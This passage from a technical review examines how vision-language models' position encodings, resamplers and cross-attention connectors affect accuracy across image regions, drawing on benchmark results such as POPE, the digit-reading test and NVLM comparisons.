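| Manhattan | Centre | 23 | 86.5% | 38.0% |
| Reversed Manhattan | Corners | 23 | 81.2% | 50.8% |
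| Counted from both centre and corners | Between centre and corners | 12 | 81.2% | 52.4% |

The Manhattan scheme and its reverse have the same average distance from text to patches and the same spread, but the reversed scheme scored 5.3 points lower on POPE. Shorter distances alone therefore can't explain the Manhattan result. The two schemes differ in which patches are near the text and, presumably, in which patches can attend to the most others.

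The third scheme has about half the spread of the other two, so it comes closest to treating all patches alike. But it did no better than the reversed scheme on POPE and had the most invented objects. It should have done best if evening out the distances were what helped. Each result seems to come from a single training run, so small differences would mean little, but a difference of five points is hard to dismiss. The simplest reading is that much of the benefit comes from favouring the centre.

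Repeating the paste experiment on these models would test this directly. Xing and colleagues ran it only on the raster and reversed models, before the fix, and Zhao and colleagues report no accuracy by location. In both the raster and reversed models, the hit rate at the centre of the template was about 43%, roughly midway between the best and worst cells. That fits with distance, since the centre is moderately far from the question in either order. If distance is the main cause, the concentric model should do best at the centre and worst along all four edges.

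It is hard to guess how large that new gap would be. It should be smaller because the spread in distance is about fifty times smaller than in raster order. But RoPE's fast-rotating pairs of dimensions turn through large angles even in 11 steps, so a model could still learn to treat the border and the centre differently.

*C2RoPE* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a related method for three-dimensional scenes, also measures from the centre of the image. It gives each patch its raster number plus a column and a row counted from the centre, and bases the mask on distance from the centre. Exact-match accuracy on ScanQA, a set of questions about indoor scenes, rose from 27.0% with LLaVA-3D, the model it builds on, to 31.3%. On ScanRefer, where the task is to locate a described object, accuracy rose only from 50.1% to 50.5% by the more lenient criterion.

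In their analysis of LLaVA-3D, attention also did not simply fall with distance. The image tokens at the very start of the sequence, which were the farthest from the answer, received a lot of attention, as did those near the end, while those in between received little. Ye and colleagues explain the tokens at the start as attention sinks, as Huang and colleagues did for the top left corner in MRoPE models.

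### Patches on a ring

Concentric and Manhattan numbering leave some patches closer to the text than others. Circle-RoPE places the patches on a ring in the three-dimensional space of MRoPE coordinates to make all the distances equal. Each text token has three equal coordinates, so the text tokens lie on a straight line. If the ring is centred on this line and at right angles to it, every patch is equally far from any given text token.

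A small example shows the construction. Suppose an image has six patches, in two rows of three, and they sit at these points around the ring's centre:

$$(10,-10,0),\; (10,0,-10),\; (0,10,-10),\; (-10,10,0),\; (-10,0,10),\; (0,-10,10).$$

The coordinates of each point add up to zero, so all six points lie in a plane perpendicular to the text line. A text token at $(20, 20, 20)$ is $\sqrt{10^2 + 30^2 + 20^2} \approx 37.4$ away from the first patch. The other patches have the same three differences in another order, so their distances are also 37.4. Every other text token is also equally far from all six patches, though the distance depends on the token.

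However, RoPE rotates by the difference along each axis, not by this straight-line distance. The first patch is 30 steps from the text token along the height axis, and the fourth is only 10. With the original MRoPE settings in Qwen2.5-VL, the fastest height pair turns by about 54 degrees for the first patch and 18 degrees for the fourth. Patches at equal distances therefore get different rotations and can get different scores even when their content is identical. This is an example of the limit that Liu and colleagues proved for any single set of coordinates.

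The ring also gives patches different time positions, unlike ordinary MRoPE, because a ring at right angles to the text line has to vary on all three axes. The original MRoPE's time pairs rotate by up to 57 degrees per step, so the scheme could make text-to-patch attention depend more on location than before.

Unlike concentric numbering, which favours the centre, Circle-RoPE favours no patch overall. In the example, the three differences always add up to 60, so a patch that is closer on one axis is farther away on another. Which patches benefit depends on which axes the trained model relies on. Chen and colleagues count Circle-RoPE among the schemes that still penalise the distance between text and image. This is also right because the ring stays where it is while the answer grows, so all patches become more distant together.

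### A fixed distance as the answer grows

Chen and colleagues designed inter-modal distance invariant position encoding (DIPE) for that last problem. A text token keeps its normal position when it attends to other text, but takes the position of the first token in its own stretch of text when it attends to an image.

On a 6 by 6 grid under MRoPE, the first question token is $(6, 6, 6)$ steps from the top left patch and $(6, 1, 1)$ from the bottom right. A hundred tokens later, these offsets would grow to $(106, 106, 106)$ and $(106, 101, 101)$ under ordinary MRoPE. DIPE keeps the original offsets, so the image stays close, but the bottom right patch is still five steps closer than the top left one in both height and width.

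DIPE could even preserve differences between image regions that would otherwise fade with distance. The bound behind long-term decay falls fastest over short distances, so a difference of a few steps between patches matters more when the image is near the text than when it is thousands of steps away. If a model's attention followed this bound, DIPE would keep the text at a distance where attention differs most between patches.

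To test the scheme, Chen and colleagues trained models with Qwen2.5-3B as the language model and inserted 8,000 tokens of irrelevant text between each image and its question. They used 19 benchmarks, including POPE.

| Position scheme | Average, without DIPE | Average, with DIPE | POPE, without DIPE | POPE, with DIPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional RoPE | 46.3 | 48.3 | 78.5 | 81.4 |
| Original MRoPE | 44.7 | 48.8 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
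| Interleaved MRoPE | 46.5 | 48.5 | 75.1 | 83.7 |

DIPE clearly helps when a lot of text separates the image from the question. Without the added text, it made almost no difference (the interleaved model averaged 51.4 with DIPE and 51.5 without). This is expected, because an ordinary question directly follows the image, so DIPE changes its position by only a few steps. The paste experiment also used short questions, so DIPE would probably barely change the gap found there.

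The scores with DIPE also allow a rough test of whether uneven distances hurt. All three models anchor the text right after the image, but they differ greatly in how unequally they treat the patches. The inequality is largest with one-dimensional RoPE, smaller with interleaved MRoPE, and smallest with the original MRoPE, whose row and column pairs rotate slowly. The models' average scores are within half a point of one another, which suggests that the inequality hardly matters. On POPE, however, scores rise from 81.4 to 83.7 to 85.6 as the inequality shrinks, as one would expect if unequal treatment caused errors.

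Three models are too few to decide between these readings, especially because one-dimensional RoPE also puts the top left corner much farther from the text in absolute terms. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of text after the image but not the object's position in the image, so their results can't show whether the extra errors on POPE were concentrated in one region.

### Error counts before and after position calibration

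The method of Li and colleagues comes with the one before-and-after comparison by location among these schemes. It works on a finished model, without training, and has two parts. *Cross-modal position calibration* compresses the position numbers of the image when text attends to it. With the setting they chose, each patch counts as half a step. In LLaVA-1.5, the top left corner moves from 576 steps away to 288.5 and the bottom right stays at 1, so the difference between them is halved. (An earlier form of the method gave all the patches the same position, which removes the difference completely.)

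The second part is a form of contrastive decoding. The model answers once normally and once with the most attended patches blurred, and the method favours answers that score better in the normal run.

Li and colleagues divided the image tokens into head, middle and tail parts, which in raster order correspond to the top, middle and bottom of the image, and reported how often LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in each.

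| Method | Head | Middle | Tail | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28% | 21% | 15% | 13 points |
| With the method | 11% | 13% | 10% | 3 points |

The original model's errors follow the same gradient as in the paste experiment, with the most at the top. The method reduced errors everywhere and made the three rates almost equal. If all three rates had fallen in the same proportion, they would be about 15%, 11% and 8%, and the range would have narrowed only to 7 points. The rate fell by 61% in the head, 38% in the middle and 33% in the tail.

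This is better evidence of a shrinking gap than any rise in a benchmark average, but it doesn't show that calibration caused it. Li and colleagues credit calibration, but they label the second row as their method, which may include contrastive decoding. Contrastive decoding helped more than calibration on POPE's set of frequent but absent objects, where accuracy was 80.0% for the original model, 82.3% with calibration alone, 85.1% with contrastive decoding alone and 86.0% with both. The change may also be too large for calibration to explain, since calibration only halves the difference in distance, whereas the difference between head and tail fell from 13 points to 1.

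Li and colleagues don't give the number of questions behind each percentage. If each part had 500 questions, the original 13-point difference would be five standard errors, but the remaining differences of up to 3 points would be indistinguishable from noise. Objects near the top of a photograph are also often smaller and farther from the camera, so a decoding method that mainly helped with difficult objects would narrow the gap between top and bottom without correcting any effect of position.

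One of their variants suggests that other factors matter besides the distance between text and image. When they compressed the spacing between all positions in the sequence, including those of neighbouring words, the model did better still on POPE but invented more objects in its descriptions. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of position bias within text and within images, as well as between the two. It could equally mean that part of the POPE gain comes from changing how the language model processes its whole input, which would improve answers wherever the object is in the image.

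## Resamplers that replace the patch grid with learned queries

All the position schemes above keep one image token per patch or small block of patches. A resampler replaces the patches with a fixed number of new tokens, one per learned query. Each new token can combine information from the whole image, so the mask and position numbers no longer correspond to fixed places in the image.

Resamplers were common in 2022 and 2023, but some well-known model families have since dropped them. BLIP-2, a resampler model from that period, is still useful evidence because its accuracy varied between image regions even though its language model processes the image tokens with neither a causal mask nor RoPE.

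### How learned queries read an image

The encoder supplies $N$ patch vectors, and the resampler computes a key $k_n$ and a value $v_n$ from each. It also has $K$ learned queries $q_1, \dots, q_K$. The $i$-th output token is a weighted sum of the values:

$$z_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_{i,n}\, v_n, \qquad a_{i,n} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_n / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp(q_i^\top k_m / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. Real resamplers use several attention heads and often several layers, which repeat this step. The queries are parameters of the model, so every image gets the same ones. *Perceiver* (2021), an early design of this kind, compares them to learned position encodings.

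The sum over $n$ does not depend on order, so shuffling the patch vectors out of raster order before this step would leave every $z_i$ unchanged. A patch's location affects the output only if its vector or key contains information about that location.

This doesn't guarantee equal treatment. The total weight that patch $n$ gets from all the queries is

$$w_n = \sum_{i=1}^{K} a_{i,n} .$$

These totals add up to $K$ over the whole image, so an equal share would be $K/N$ per patch. Nothing in the formula enforces equal shares. Suppose an image has four patches in a row and a resampler has two queries with these weights:

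| | Left edge | Centre left | Centre right | Right edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Query 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total weight | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The edges get a fifth of the weight of the patch at centre left. If the queries behave this way for most images, the model could be worse at recognising objects near the edges, whatever the language model does with the two tokens afterwards. (The effect is smaller than the weights suggest, because the encoder has already spread some information about each patch to the others.)

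### Three resamplers

The resampler in *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) is called the Q-Former. Its 32 queries attend to one another in every layer and to the patches in every second layer. It outputs 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. One of the image encoders used in the paper outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, more than ten times as many numbers in total. A final layer converts the 32 vectors to the size of the language model's word vectors, and they are then placed before the text.

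The Q-Former first learned from captioned images through three tasks: matching the image to its caption, generating the caption, and telling a correct caption from a wrong one. In the first task, only the query that best matches the caption counts towards the score. Li and colleagues wanted the queries to extract whatever was most relevant to the text. But captions usually describe the main things in a picture, so this training doesn't reward the queries for covering the whole picture.

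*Flamingo* (2022) used a Perceiver resampler, in which the queries can attend to one another as well as to the patches. The resampler adds no encoding of rows and columns because its developers saw no improvement from one. They think their encoder, a convolutional network, already supplied that information. Flamingo's language model reads the resampled tokens through cross-attention layers instead of as part of the text sequence.

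Qwen-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2-VL, has a simpler adapter. Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Qwen-VL*, used a single cross-attention layer with 256 queries and added two-dimensional position encodings to the queries and keys, to avoid losing positional detail. If $e_i$ encodes the place assigned to query $i$ and $p_n$ the place of patch $n$, the raw score becomes

$$(q_i + e_i)^\top (k_n + p_n) = q_i^\top k_n + q_i^\top p_n + e_i^\top k_n + e_i^\top p_n ,$$

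leaving out the learned projections. The last term depends only on the two places, so it can make each query prefer the patches near its own place.

### How an order effect can return

The language model still assigns positions to the $K$ tokens and, if it is causal, prevents each token from attending to later ones. With 32 tokens, the first is 32 steps from the question and can attend only to itself, while the last is one step away and can attend to all 32.

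If query 3 always attended to the left edge of the image, information about that edge would arrive in an early, distant token with little context. In a second training run, query 30 might attend to the left edge instead. Two models of the same design could then be weak in different regions for reasons unrelated to geometry.

The order effect might be more predictable in Qwen-VL. The two-dimensional encodings of its 256 queries suggest that they form a 16 by 16 grid. If they do, and each query attends mostly to its own part of the image, the resampler outputs a coarser grid of image features in raster order. The top left features would then again be the farthest from the question in the token sequence.

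In *Seeing is Understanding*, full attention among a resampler's tokens raised POPE scores, so masking can affect performance even when the tokens have no geometric order. Whether masking also favours some image regions depends on whether individual queries specialise in regions.

### What individual queries attend to

In some models, learned queries specialise by image region without an instruction to do so. *Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver* (2022) averaged attention maps over the validation images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. With 64 queries, each query aligned with the position encodings, and the model behaved much like an ordinary vision transformer. When training randomly hid some of the queries, the first query instead attended to much of the image, with slightly more weight in the middle, where the objects usually are. These models only classified images.

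BLIP-2's queries seem less orderly. *Slot-VLM* (2024) mapped the attention of all 32 queries in each of the Q-Former's 12 heads for two images. The same query attended to different regions in different heads, and within a head, a few queries usually collected most of the information, so the queries did not have clearly separate roles. This evidence is weak because it covers only two images, but it makes a strong inherited order effect less likely in BLIP-2.

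Other studies found that the queries overlap and miss things. *Honeybee* (Cha, Kang and colleagues, 2023) shows a resampler that attends mostly to a man in the picture and largely skips the meals, the cups and the people behind him. *DeCo* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses attention weights and gradients to trace how much each patch contributed to each query, and each query to each word of a description. In a picture of several remote controls, many of the 64 queries drew on nearly the same patches, and none preserved the purple and red buttons that the description mentioned. Each paper uses its example to show the advantages of a new connector, so these may be unusually clear cases.

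Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues provide more systematic evidence in *Lost in Space* (2024). They trained a single linear layer on the output of two Q-Formers, from BLIP-2 and its instruction-tuned successor InstructBLIP. One task was to predict the box around a described object. Another was to judge captions that combined an object's description with one of nine locations, such as "top left", where guessing gives 50%.

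| Q-Former | Object boxes, frozen | Object boxes, trained with the layer | Locations, frozen | Locations, trained with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 30.3% | 71.7% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 19.9% | 69.3% | 63.1% | 80.9% |

The frozen Q-Formers supplied little usable information about location, but the same architecture supplied far more when its training required that information. So the loss comes mainly from what the queries had learned to extract, rather than from having only 32 of them.

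Pantazopoulos and colleagues also compared accuracy on the box task across broad object categories. Accuracy was lower for categories whose boxes lay farther from the centre of the image and higher for those with larger boxes. They infer that the Q-Former summarises the most central things and ignores outliers. That fits the unequal weights in the example above, but the comparison covers only a few categories, which differ in much more than their average distance from the centre.

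In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the original patch vectors from the output of three connectors, including the resampler in the open model Idefics2, which turns 576 patches into 64 tokens. They measured the error for each patch and found that areas with large errors predicted where models performed poorly. It would be easy to average these errors by location over many images, which would show whether the resampler loses more information at the edges without querying the language model.

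### The digit-reading study

Zhang, Hu and colleagues published the most relevant test of whole models in early 2024, in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*. They varied four factors, including location, to find out why models fail on small details. The models they tested are now far behind the best ones, but have usefully different designs.

They printed three-digit numbers on a white background in the form "a=665" and asked which number was assigned to the variable "a". For four of the models, they divided the image into cells of 28 by 28 pixels, each covering four patches, and centred the text in one cell at a time. For Fuyu-8B, which has larger patches, each cell covered one patch. They tested each position with 100 random numbers. In a second condition, they added distractors, which were numbers assigned to other letters. They used nine distractors for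 Qwen-VL-Chat and one for the other models.

The score was a string similarity that gives partial credit. It is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both strings, so answering 565 when the number is 665 scores $2 \times 2/6$, or 67%.

| Model | Connector | Language model | Test positions | Image tokens per position | Where it was weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | Flan-T5-XXL | 8 × 8 | 0.5 | Left and right sides |
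| InstructBLIP | Q-Former that also reads the question | Vicuna-13B | 8 × 8 | 0.5 | Left and right sides |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | One-layer adapter | Qwen-7B | 16 × 16 | 1 | Some places, mainly on the right |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Small network applied to each patch | Vicuna-13B | 12 × 12 | 4 | No weakness on the right |
| Fuyu-8B | None | Persimmon-8B | 10 × 10 | 1 | First row and right side |

Qwen-VL-Chat had near-perfect scores at most positions, but its best and worst positions differed by 58 points. If a model read 98% of the numbers correctly everywhere, chance alone would produce a range of only about 7 points across 256 positions with 100 numbers each. The gap is therefore too large to be explained by chance, although a single bad position could produce it. Zhang and colleagues show the other results as coloured maps and describe them in words, so the sizes of the models' gaps are hard to compare.

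The task was also close to the limit of legibility. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose steeply up to a font size of about 8 and then levelled off, and the location test used that size. Using such small text makes small disadvantages visible, but the gaps would probably be smaller for larger text. With distractors, a low score could also mean that the model read the wrong number because it failed to find the target, rather than failing to recognise it.

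### What the BLIP-2 result rules out

BLIP-2's language model, Flan-T5, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in the 32 image tokens and the question, and lets every token attend to every other. The decoder then writes the answer. Instead of using RoPE, the encoder adds to each attention score a learned number that depends on how far apart the two tokens are. So BLIP-2 has no causal mask over the image, no RoPE and no patches in raster order, but it was still worse at reading numbers on the left and right.

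Distance could still matter, since Flan-T5's learned position biases could give more weight to some of the 32 tokens than others. But that would lower accuracy on both sides of the image only if the queries covering those sides were in unfavourable places in the sequence, and BLIP-2's queries don't seem to divide the image that neatly.

Token order also seems unlikely to explain the pattern. In raster order, distance from the question falls steadily from the top left to the bottom right, so it can't make both sides weak and the middle strong. The pattern looks more like a bias towards the centre, which could come from the image encoder, the Q-Former or the training data.

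InstructBLIP supports this reading. It has the same image encoder as BLIP-2 and a similar Q-Former, but its language model uses both a causal mask and RoPE, and it was also weak on both sides of the image. LLaVA-1.5 has the same language model as InstructBLIP but a different encoder and connector, and it wasn't weak on the right. The side weakness therefore seems to depend on the encoder and connector. These comparisons weren't matched, though, since the models also differ in training data and resolution.

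They also can't separate the effect of the Q-Former from that of the encoder. To do that, someone would have to train the same encoder and language model once with a Q-Former and once with a plain connector, then repeat the digit test on both.

Fuyu-8B, by contrast, has no image encoder, so its patches exchange no information before they reach the language model, and the causal mask should matter more than in the other models. Its score dropped sharply in the first row. This fits a shortage of context better than an effect of distance, which would produce a gradual decline over all ten rows. Each number in Fuyu's test also lay within a single patch, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 a number in the top row of cells covered patches in two rows, and the lower patches had more context.

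But context may not be the whole explanation, since the model should need little information from neighbouring patches to read a number contained entirely in one patch. Zhang and colleagues found that when the number was in the first row, the answer attended strongly to every patch from the start of the image up to the number, in roughly layers 13 to 27 of 36. This didn't happen when the number was in a later row. They don't identify the cause.

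### Text layout, training data and resolution

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gaps come from the layout of text in training images. Text runs from left to right and tends to be near the centre, so models are trained on less text on the right and along the margins.

This would explain why four of the five models were weak on the right. It may also explain why BLIP-2 was weak on the left as well. Li and colleagues trained BLIP-2 on randomly cropped and mirrored images, which would even out any difference between left and right but leave less text in the margins than in the centre. The explanation fits LLaVA-1.5 less well, because that model was trained on some of the same text-reading data as InstructBLIP (OCR-VQA and TextCaps) but wasn't weak on the right.

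A model can be weaker on the right side of an image even when the image contains no text. Rizzoli and colleagues tested Molmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on plain objects. It recognised shapes almost perfectly everywhere except in the top right corner, where it also did worst on colour. Molmo is a different model from the five older ones, so text layout could still be the whole cause of their weak regions.

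More training on reading text can raise accuracy nearly everywhere in the image and still leave gaps. Qwen-VL was trained on 24.8 million text-reading samples, while BLIP-2 had no explicit training in reading text. Qwen-VL-Chat read text far more accurately than BLIP-2 but still failed at some positions.

Resolution is another confound. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP used images of 224 by 224 pixels, LLaVA-1.5 used 336 by 336 and Qwen-VL-Chat used 448 by 448. The digits were the same size in pixels for every model, so low resolution didn't make them blurrier, but resolution might have affected the encoder's location bias. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) compared versions of CLIP and found less location bias with smaller patches or a higher resolution, including in the step from 224 to 336 pixels. LLaVA-1.5's higher accuracy on the right side of the image could therefore come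 from its encoder's resolution rather than from keeping all its patches. The paper also traces much of the encoders' bias to training on pairs of images and text, and all four models with encoders use ones trained this way.

Zhang and colleagues moved text across patch boundaries and found that horizontal boundaries, which split every digit into an upper and a lower half, generally hurt accuracy more than vertical ones. The split itself is a more likely cause than token order. One of their explanations is that vertically adjacent patches end up far apart in the language model's sequence, but then the effect should be largest in LLaVA-1.5, which keeps raster order, and absent from the resampler models. Instead, LLaVA-1.5 was the only model that read the text noticeably better when a horizontal boundary cut it.

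### Connectors that keep the grid

Some connectors reduce the number of tokens without letting the queries choose freely what to keep. Average pooling is the simplest. Yao and colleagues' DeCo divides the 24 by 24 grid into blocks of two by two and averages each block:

$$z_{r,c} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(x_{2r-1,\,2c-1} + x_{2r-1,\,2c} + x_{2r,\,2c-1} + x_{2r,\,2c}\right).$$

A linear layer then converts the results to the language model's format. Every patch has a total weight of one quarter, wherever it is in the image.

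Honeybee offers two other options. The *C-Abstractor* puts convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring patches, before and after a similar pooling step. The *D-Abstractor* keeps learned queries but starts each one at its own reference point, and these points are spread evenly over the image. Each query samples patches near its point, though training can change how far away it samples.

Yao and colleagues compared these connectors using the LLaVA-1.5 data and Vicuna-7B. In the next table, the spatial average covers six tasks about where things are and how they relate. Yao and colleagues average five scores out of 100 with one out of 200, but the figures here put all six on the same scale. RefCOCO is a grounding test.

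| Connector | Image tokens | Spatial average | RefCOCO | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no compression | 576 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 86.8 |
| Average pooling (DeCo) | 144 | 46.3 | 43.4 | 85.9 |
| C-Abstractor | 144 | 44.7 | 40.6 | 84.5 |
| D-Abstractor | 144 | not reported | 32.9 | 84.6 |
| Q-Former | 144 | 34.8 | 15.1 | 79.0 |

Average pooling scored nearly as well as keeping all 576 tokens, while the Q-Former scored much worse than the other compressed versions with the same number of tokens. Cha and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained their own models. On the same six tasks, a resampler with 144 tokens averaged 43.9 and the C-Abstractor 53.5. With 256 tokens, the resampler averaged 45.6, below the 52.6 of a plain linear connector.

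The Q-Former's result partly reflects short training. It was trained on 558,000 captioned images in the first stage, compared with 129 million images for the original BLIP-2. Qwen-VL, a resampler model trained on 1.4 billion image-text pairs and millions of grounding examples, scored 89.4 on RefCOCO. Yao and colleagues limit their claim to training with limited data and computing power. So a resampler can learn to preserve locations, but it needs much more training than a connector that keeps the grid.

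None of these scores is a positional accuracy gap, so they don't show whether the Q-Former's extra errors were concentrated near the edges.

DeCo's average pooling gives all patches the same weight, which a resampler may not do. But its 144 tokens are in raster order again, which brings back a smaller version of the order effect that a resampler can avoid. With one-dimensional RoPE, the top left block is 144 steps from the question and the bottom right block is 1 step away. This difference in distance is about a quarter of what it was with 576 tokens. The order also means that only the last block can attend to all the others.

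### Why some later models dropped resamplers

*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) introduced Idefics3, which replaced Idefics2's resampler. The stated reason was that the resampler left too few tokens for reading text, not that it caused regional gaps. It turned an image of up to 980 by 980 pixels into 64 tokens, or about 77 patches per token if the patches are 14 pixels wide. Idefics3 instead merges every four patches into one token by rearranging their numbers (*pixel shuffle*). It also cuts large images into tiles of 364 by 364 pixels, each of which becomes 169 tokens.

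Wang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen2-VL accepts images of any resolution and turns them into a variable number of tokens. An adapter that always produces 256 tokens can't do this, which was probably one reason for replacing it, though they don't say so. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes the replacement, a small network that merges neighbouring patches, as a simple way to shorten the sequence.

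The effect of resamplers on regional gaps is still poorly measured. Apparently, no test published in 2025 or 2026 moves an object around a single image in a resampler model. The closest tests change the order of whole images. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* gives an example in which Idefics2 mistook a dog for a cat after the images changed places. *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025) tested MiniCPM-V 2.6, another resampler model, on chart questions. The model answered 59.1% correctly when the relevant image came first, 55.1% when it was in the middle and 55.9% when it came last.

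These results confirm that the language model's order effects still apply to a resampler's tokens. When a prompt has several images, each image's tokens stay together, so moving an image moves all of its regions. Within one image, each region's information may be spread over many tokens, which could cancel most of the effect. Repeating the digit test on Idefics2, with the 64 tokens in normal and in reversed order, would show how much of the effect remains. Any difference between the two accuracy maps would come from the language model, while a weakness in the same region of both maps would come from the resampler, the encoder or the training data.

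## Cross-attention designs that keep the image out of the text sequence

A cross-attention design keeps the image out of the text sequence, whereas a resampler's tokens usually join that sequence, where the language model gives them an order. In a cross-attention design, the language model's own layers process only text, and extra layers between them let each text token attend to the image features.

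### The gated layer

Many later models of this kind started from *Flamingo*. Its developers at DeepMind froze a language model trained on text and inserted new cross-attention layers between the existing ones. Suppose a text token has the vector $y$ and the image has the features $x_1, \dots, x_N$, which in Flamingo are the 64 outputs of its resampler. The new layer takes a weighted sum over the image features, as a resampler does, but its query comes from the text token instead of being a fixed parameter:

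$$c(y) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n\, W_V x_n, \qquad a_n \propto \exp\left((W_Q y)^\top W_K x_n / \sqrt{d}\right),$$

where the weights $a_n$ add up to 1, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The layer adds this sum to the text token's vector through a gate:

$$y' = y + \tanh(\alpha)\, c(y) .$$

Each layer has its own $\alpha$, a single learned number that starts at 0. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the new layers change nothing at first, so the model behaves like the original text model. As training moves $\alpha$ away from 0, the image starts to have an effect. A second gate does the same for the feed-forward network that follows, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes.

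The Flamingo paper tests these choices on a 3-billion-parameter version of the model, using a score that averages five benchmarks relative to the best published results. Removing the gates lowered the score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable. The number of cross-attention layers mattered more. The score was 68.8 with one before every fourth text layer and 59.8 with just one in the middle of the model. The largest Flamingo has 12 cross-attention layers for its 80 text layers.

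### Why order and distance drop out

As in a resampler, shuffling the image features leaves the sum $c(y)$ unchanged. Here the sum goes straight into the text token's vector, so raster order has no effect.

The causal mask doesn't apply to the image features either. The language model never updates them, so none of them gets any context there. The text tokens still have a causal mask among themselves, but each one that follows the image can attend to all its features. (With several images in a prompt, Flamingo lets each text token attend directly only to the most recent one. This treats whole images differently, but not the regions of one image.)

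The distance between a text token and an image patch also has no effect on attention if the cross-attention layer has no position encoding of its own. Text-to-patch attention is then spatially neutral in Liu and colleagues' sense. They found that neutrality conflicts with encoding the patches' arrangement, but a cross-attention layer avoids this conflict because it can leave the arrangement to the image encoder.

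Location can therefore enter only through the encoder's features, or through tags in the text. As a simplification, suppose each feature is the sum of a part $u_n$ that depends on content and a part $e_n$ that depends on location. The score, before dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, is then

$$(W_Q y)^\top W_K x_n = (W_Q y)^\top W_K u_n + (W_Q y)^\top W_K e_n .$$

If the second term tends to be larger for central patches, the model will favour the centre whatever the image shows. Removing this term would be a mistake, because a model needs location information to read words in order or to answer a question about the top left corner. The architecture allows a model to treat all regions alike, but whether it does depends on training.

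### Flamingo, Llama 3.2 Vision and NVLM

Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024 in two sizes, with 11 and 90 billion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation. In the same month, Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024) presented Nvidia's NVLM family of models in *NVLM*. The cross-attention version is NVLM-X.

| | Flamingo (80B) | Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | NVLM-X (72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
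| Cross-attention layers | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Features per image | 64 | Up to 6,400 | Up to 1,792 |
| Language model during image training | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen at first, then trained |
| Source of location information | Convolutional encoder | Learned vectors for patches and tiles | Encoder within each tile, text tags for the tiles |

Llama 3.2 Vision fits an image into up to four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, each with 1,600 patches. Graphcore's *Llama 3.2 Vision*, a walk-through of the model's code, confirms that its cross-attention layers use neither RoPE nor a causal mask. Before the encoder's first layer, the model adds a learned vector to each patch to encode its position in the image, and it uses a different set of vectors for each tile arrangement.

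*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the keys and values combine the encoder's final output with the outputs of five earlier layers, including the fourth. Because the fourth layer is so early, its output may still contain much of the original location vectors. If so, the language model has fairly direct access to each patch's location, which could help it answer spatial questions but also makes it easier to learn a preference for certain regions.

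Graphcore found a possible source of such a preference. They estimated how the location vectors alone would affect one attention head in the encoder's first layer, and found higher attention to certain vertical bands in the two right-hand tiles. They attribute this pattern to the way Meta extended a single-tile encoder to several tiles. The effect on answers could be negligible, because they selected this head from the 16 in that layer and the encoder has 40 layers.

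### Three NVLM versions on shared data

NVLM provides the best comparison between cross-attention and the usual design, because Dai and colleagues trained both kinds of model with the same language model (Qwen2-72B-Instruct), frozen encoder and collection of data. NVLM-D is decoder-only, so its image tokens join the text sequence as in LLaVA. NVLM-H is a hybrid that puts a small copy of the whole image in the sequence and processes the detailed tiles through cross-attention.

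All three cut an image into up to six tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, add the small copy as a seventh, and reduce each to 256 features. None of them uses a resampler. In a separate test, a small Flamingo model with a resampler failed to memorise 30,000 document samples, but the same model without one succeeded.

| Benchmark | NVLM-D | NVLM-X | NVLM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (photographs) | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
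| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 69.7 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| MMMU validation set (college subjects) | 59.7 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 86.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 92.6 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| OCRBench (text reading, out of 1,000) | 853 | 828 | 831 |

On VQAv2, a benchmark of ordinary questions about photographs, the decoder-only NVLM-D and the cross-attention NVLM-X are practically tied. NVLM-X scored 0.2 points lower, though it scored 0.2 points higher in a less carefully tuned comparison that used a 34-billion-parameter language model. If unequal context and distance had lowered NVLM-D's score by several points, NVLM-X should have scored higher. This is weak evidence that order effects do little harm on average, because cross-attention may have removed a real disadvantage and introduced another of about the same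 size, such as the loss of patch-to-patch attention inside the language model.

The cross-attention model was clearly worse at reading documents, by 9.7 points on DocVQA. A difference in the amount of training probably doesn't explain this. From the published batch sizes and step counts, the 72B versions of NVLM-D and NVLM-X each processed about 5.1 million examples in the second training stage. In the 34B comparison, NVLM-X processed twice as many examples as NVLM-D but still scored 9.9 points lower. (The learning rates also differed, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched.)

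The hybrid's DocVQA score was almost the same as NVLM-X's, so putting a small copy of the page in the text sequence didn't fix the shortfall. It seems to come from how the model processes the detailed tiles.

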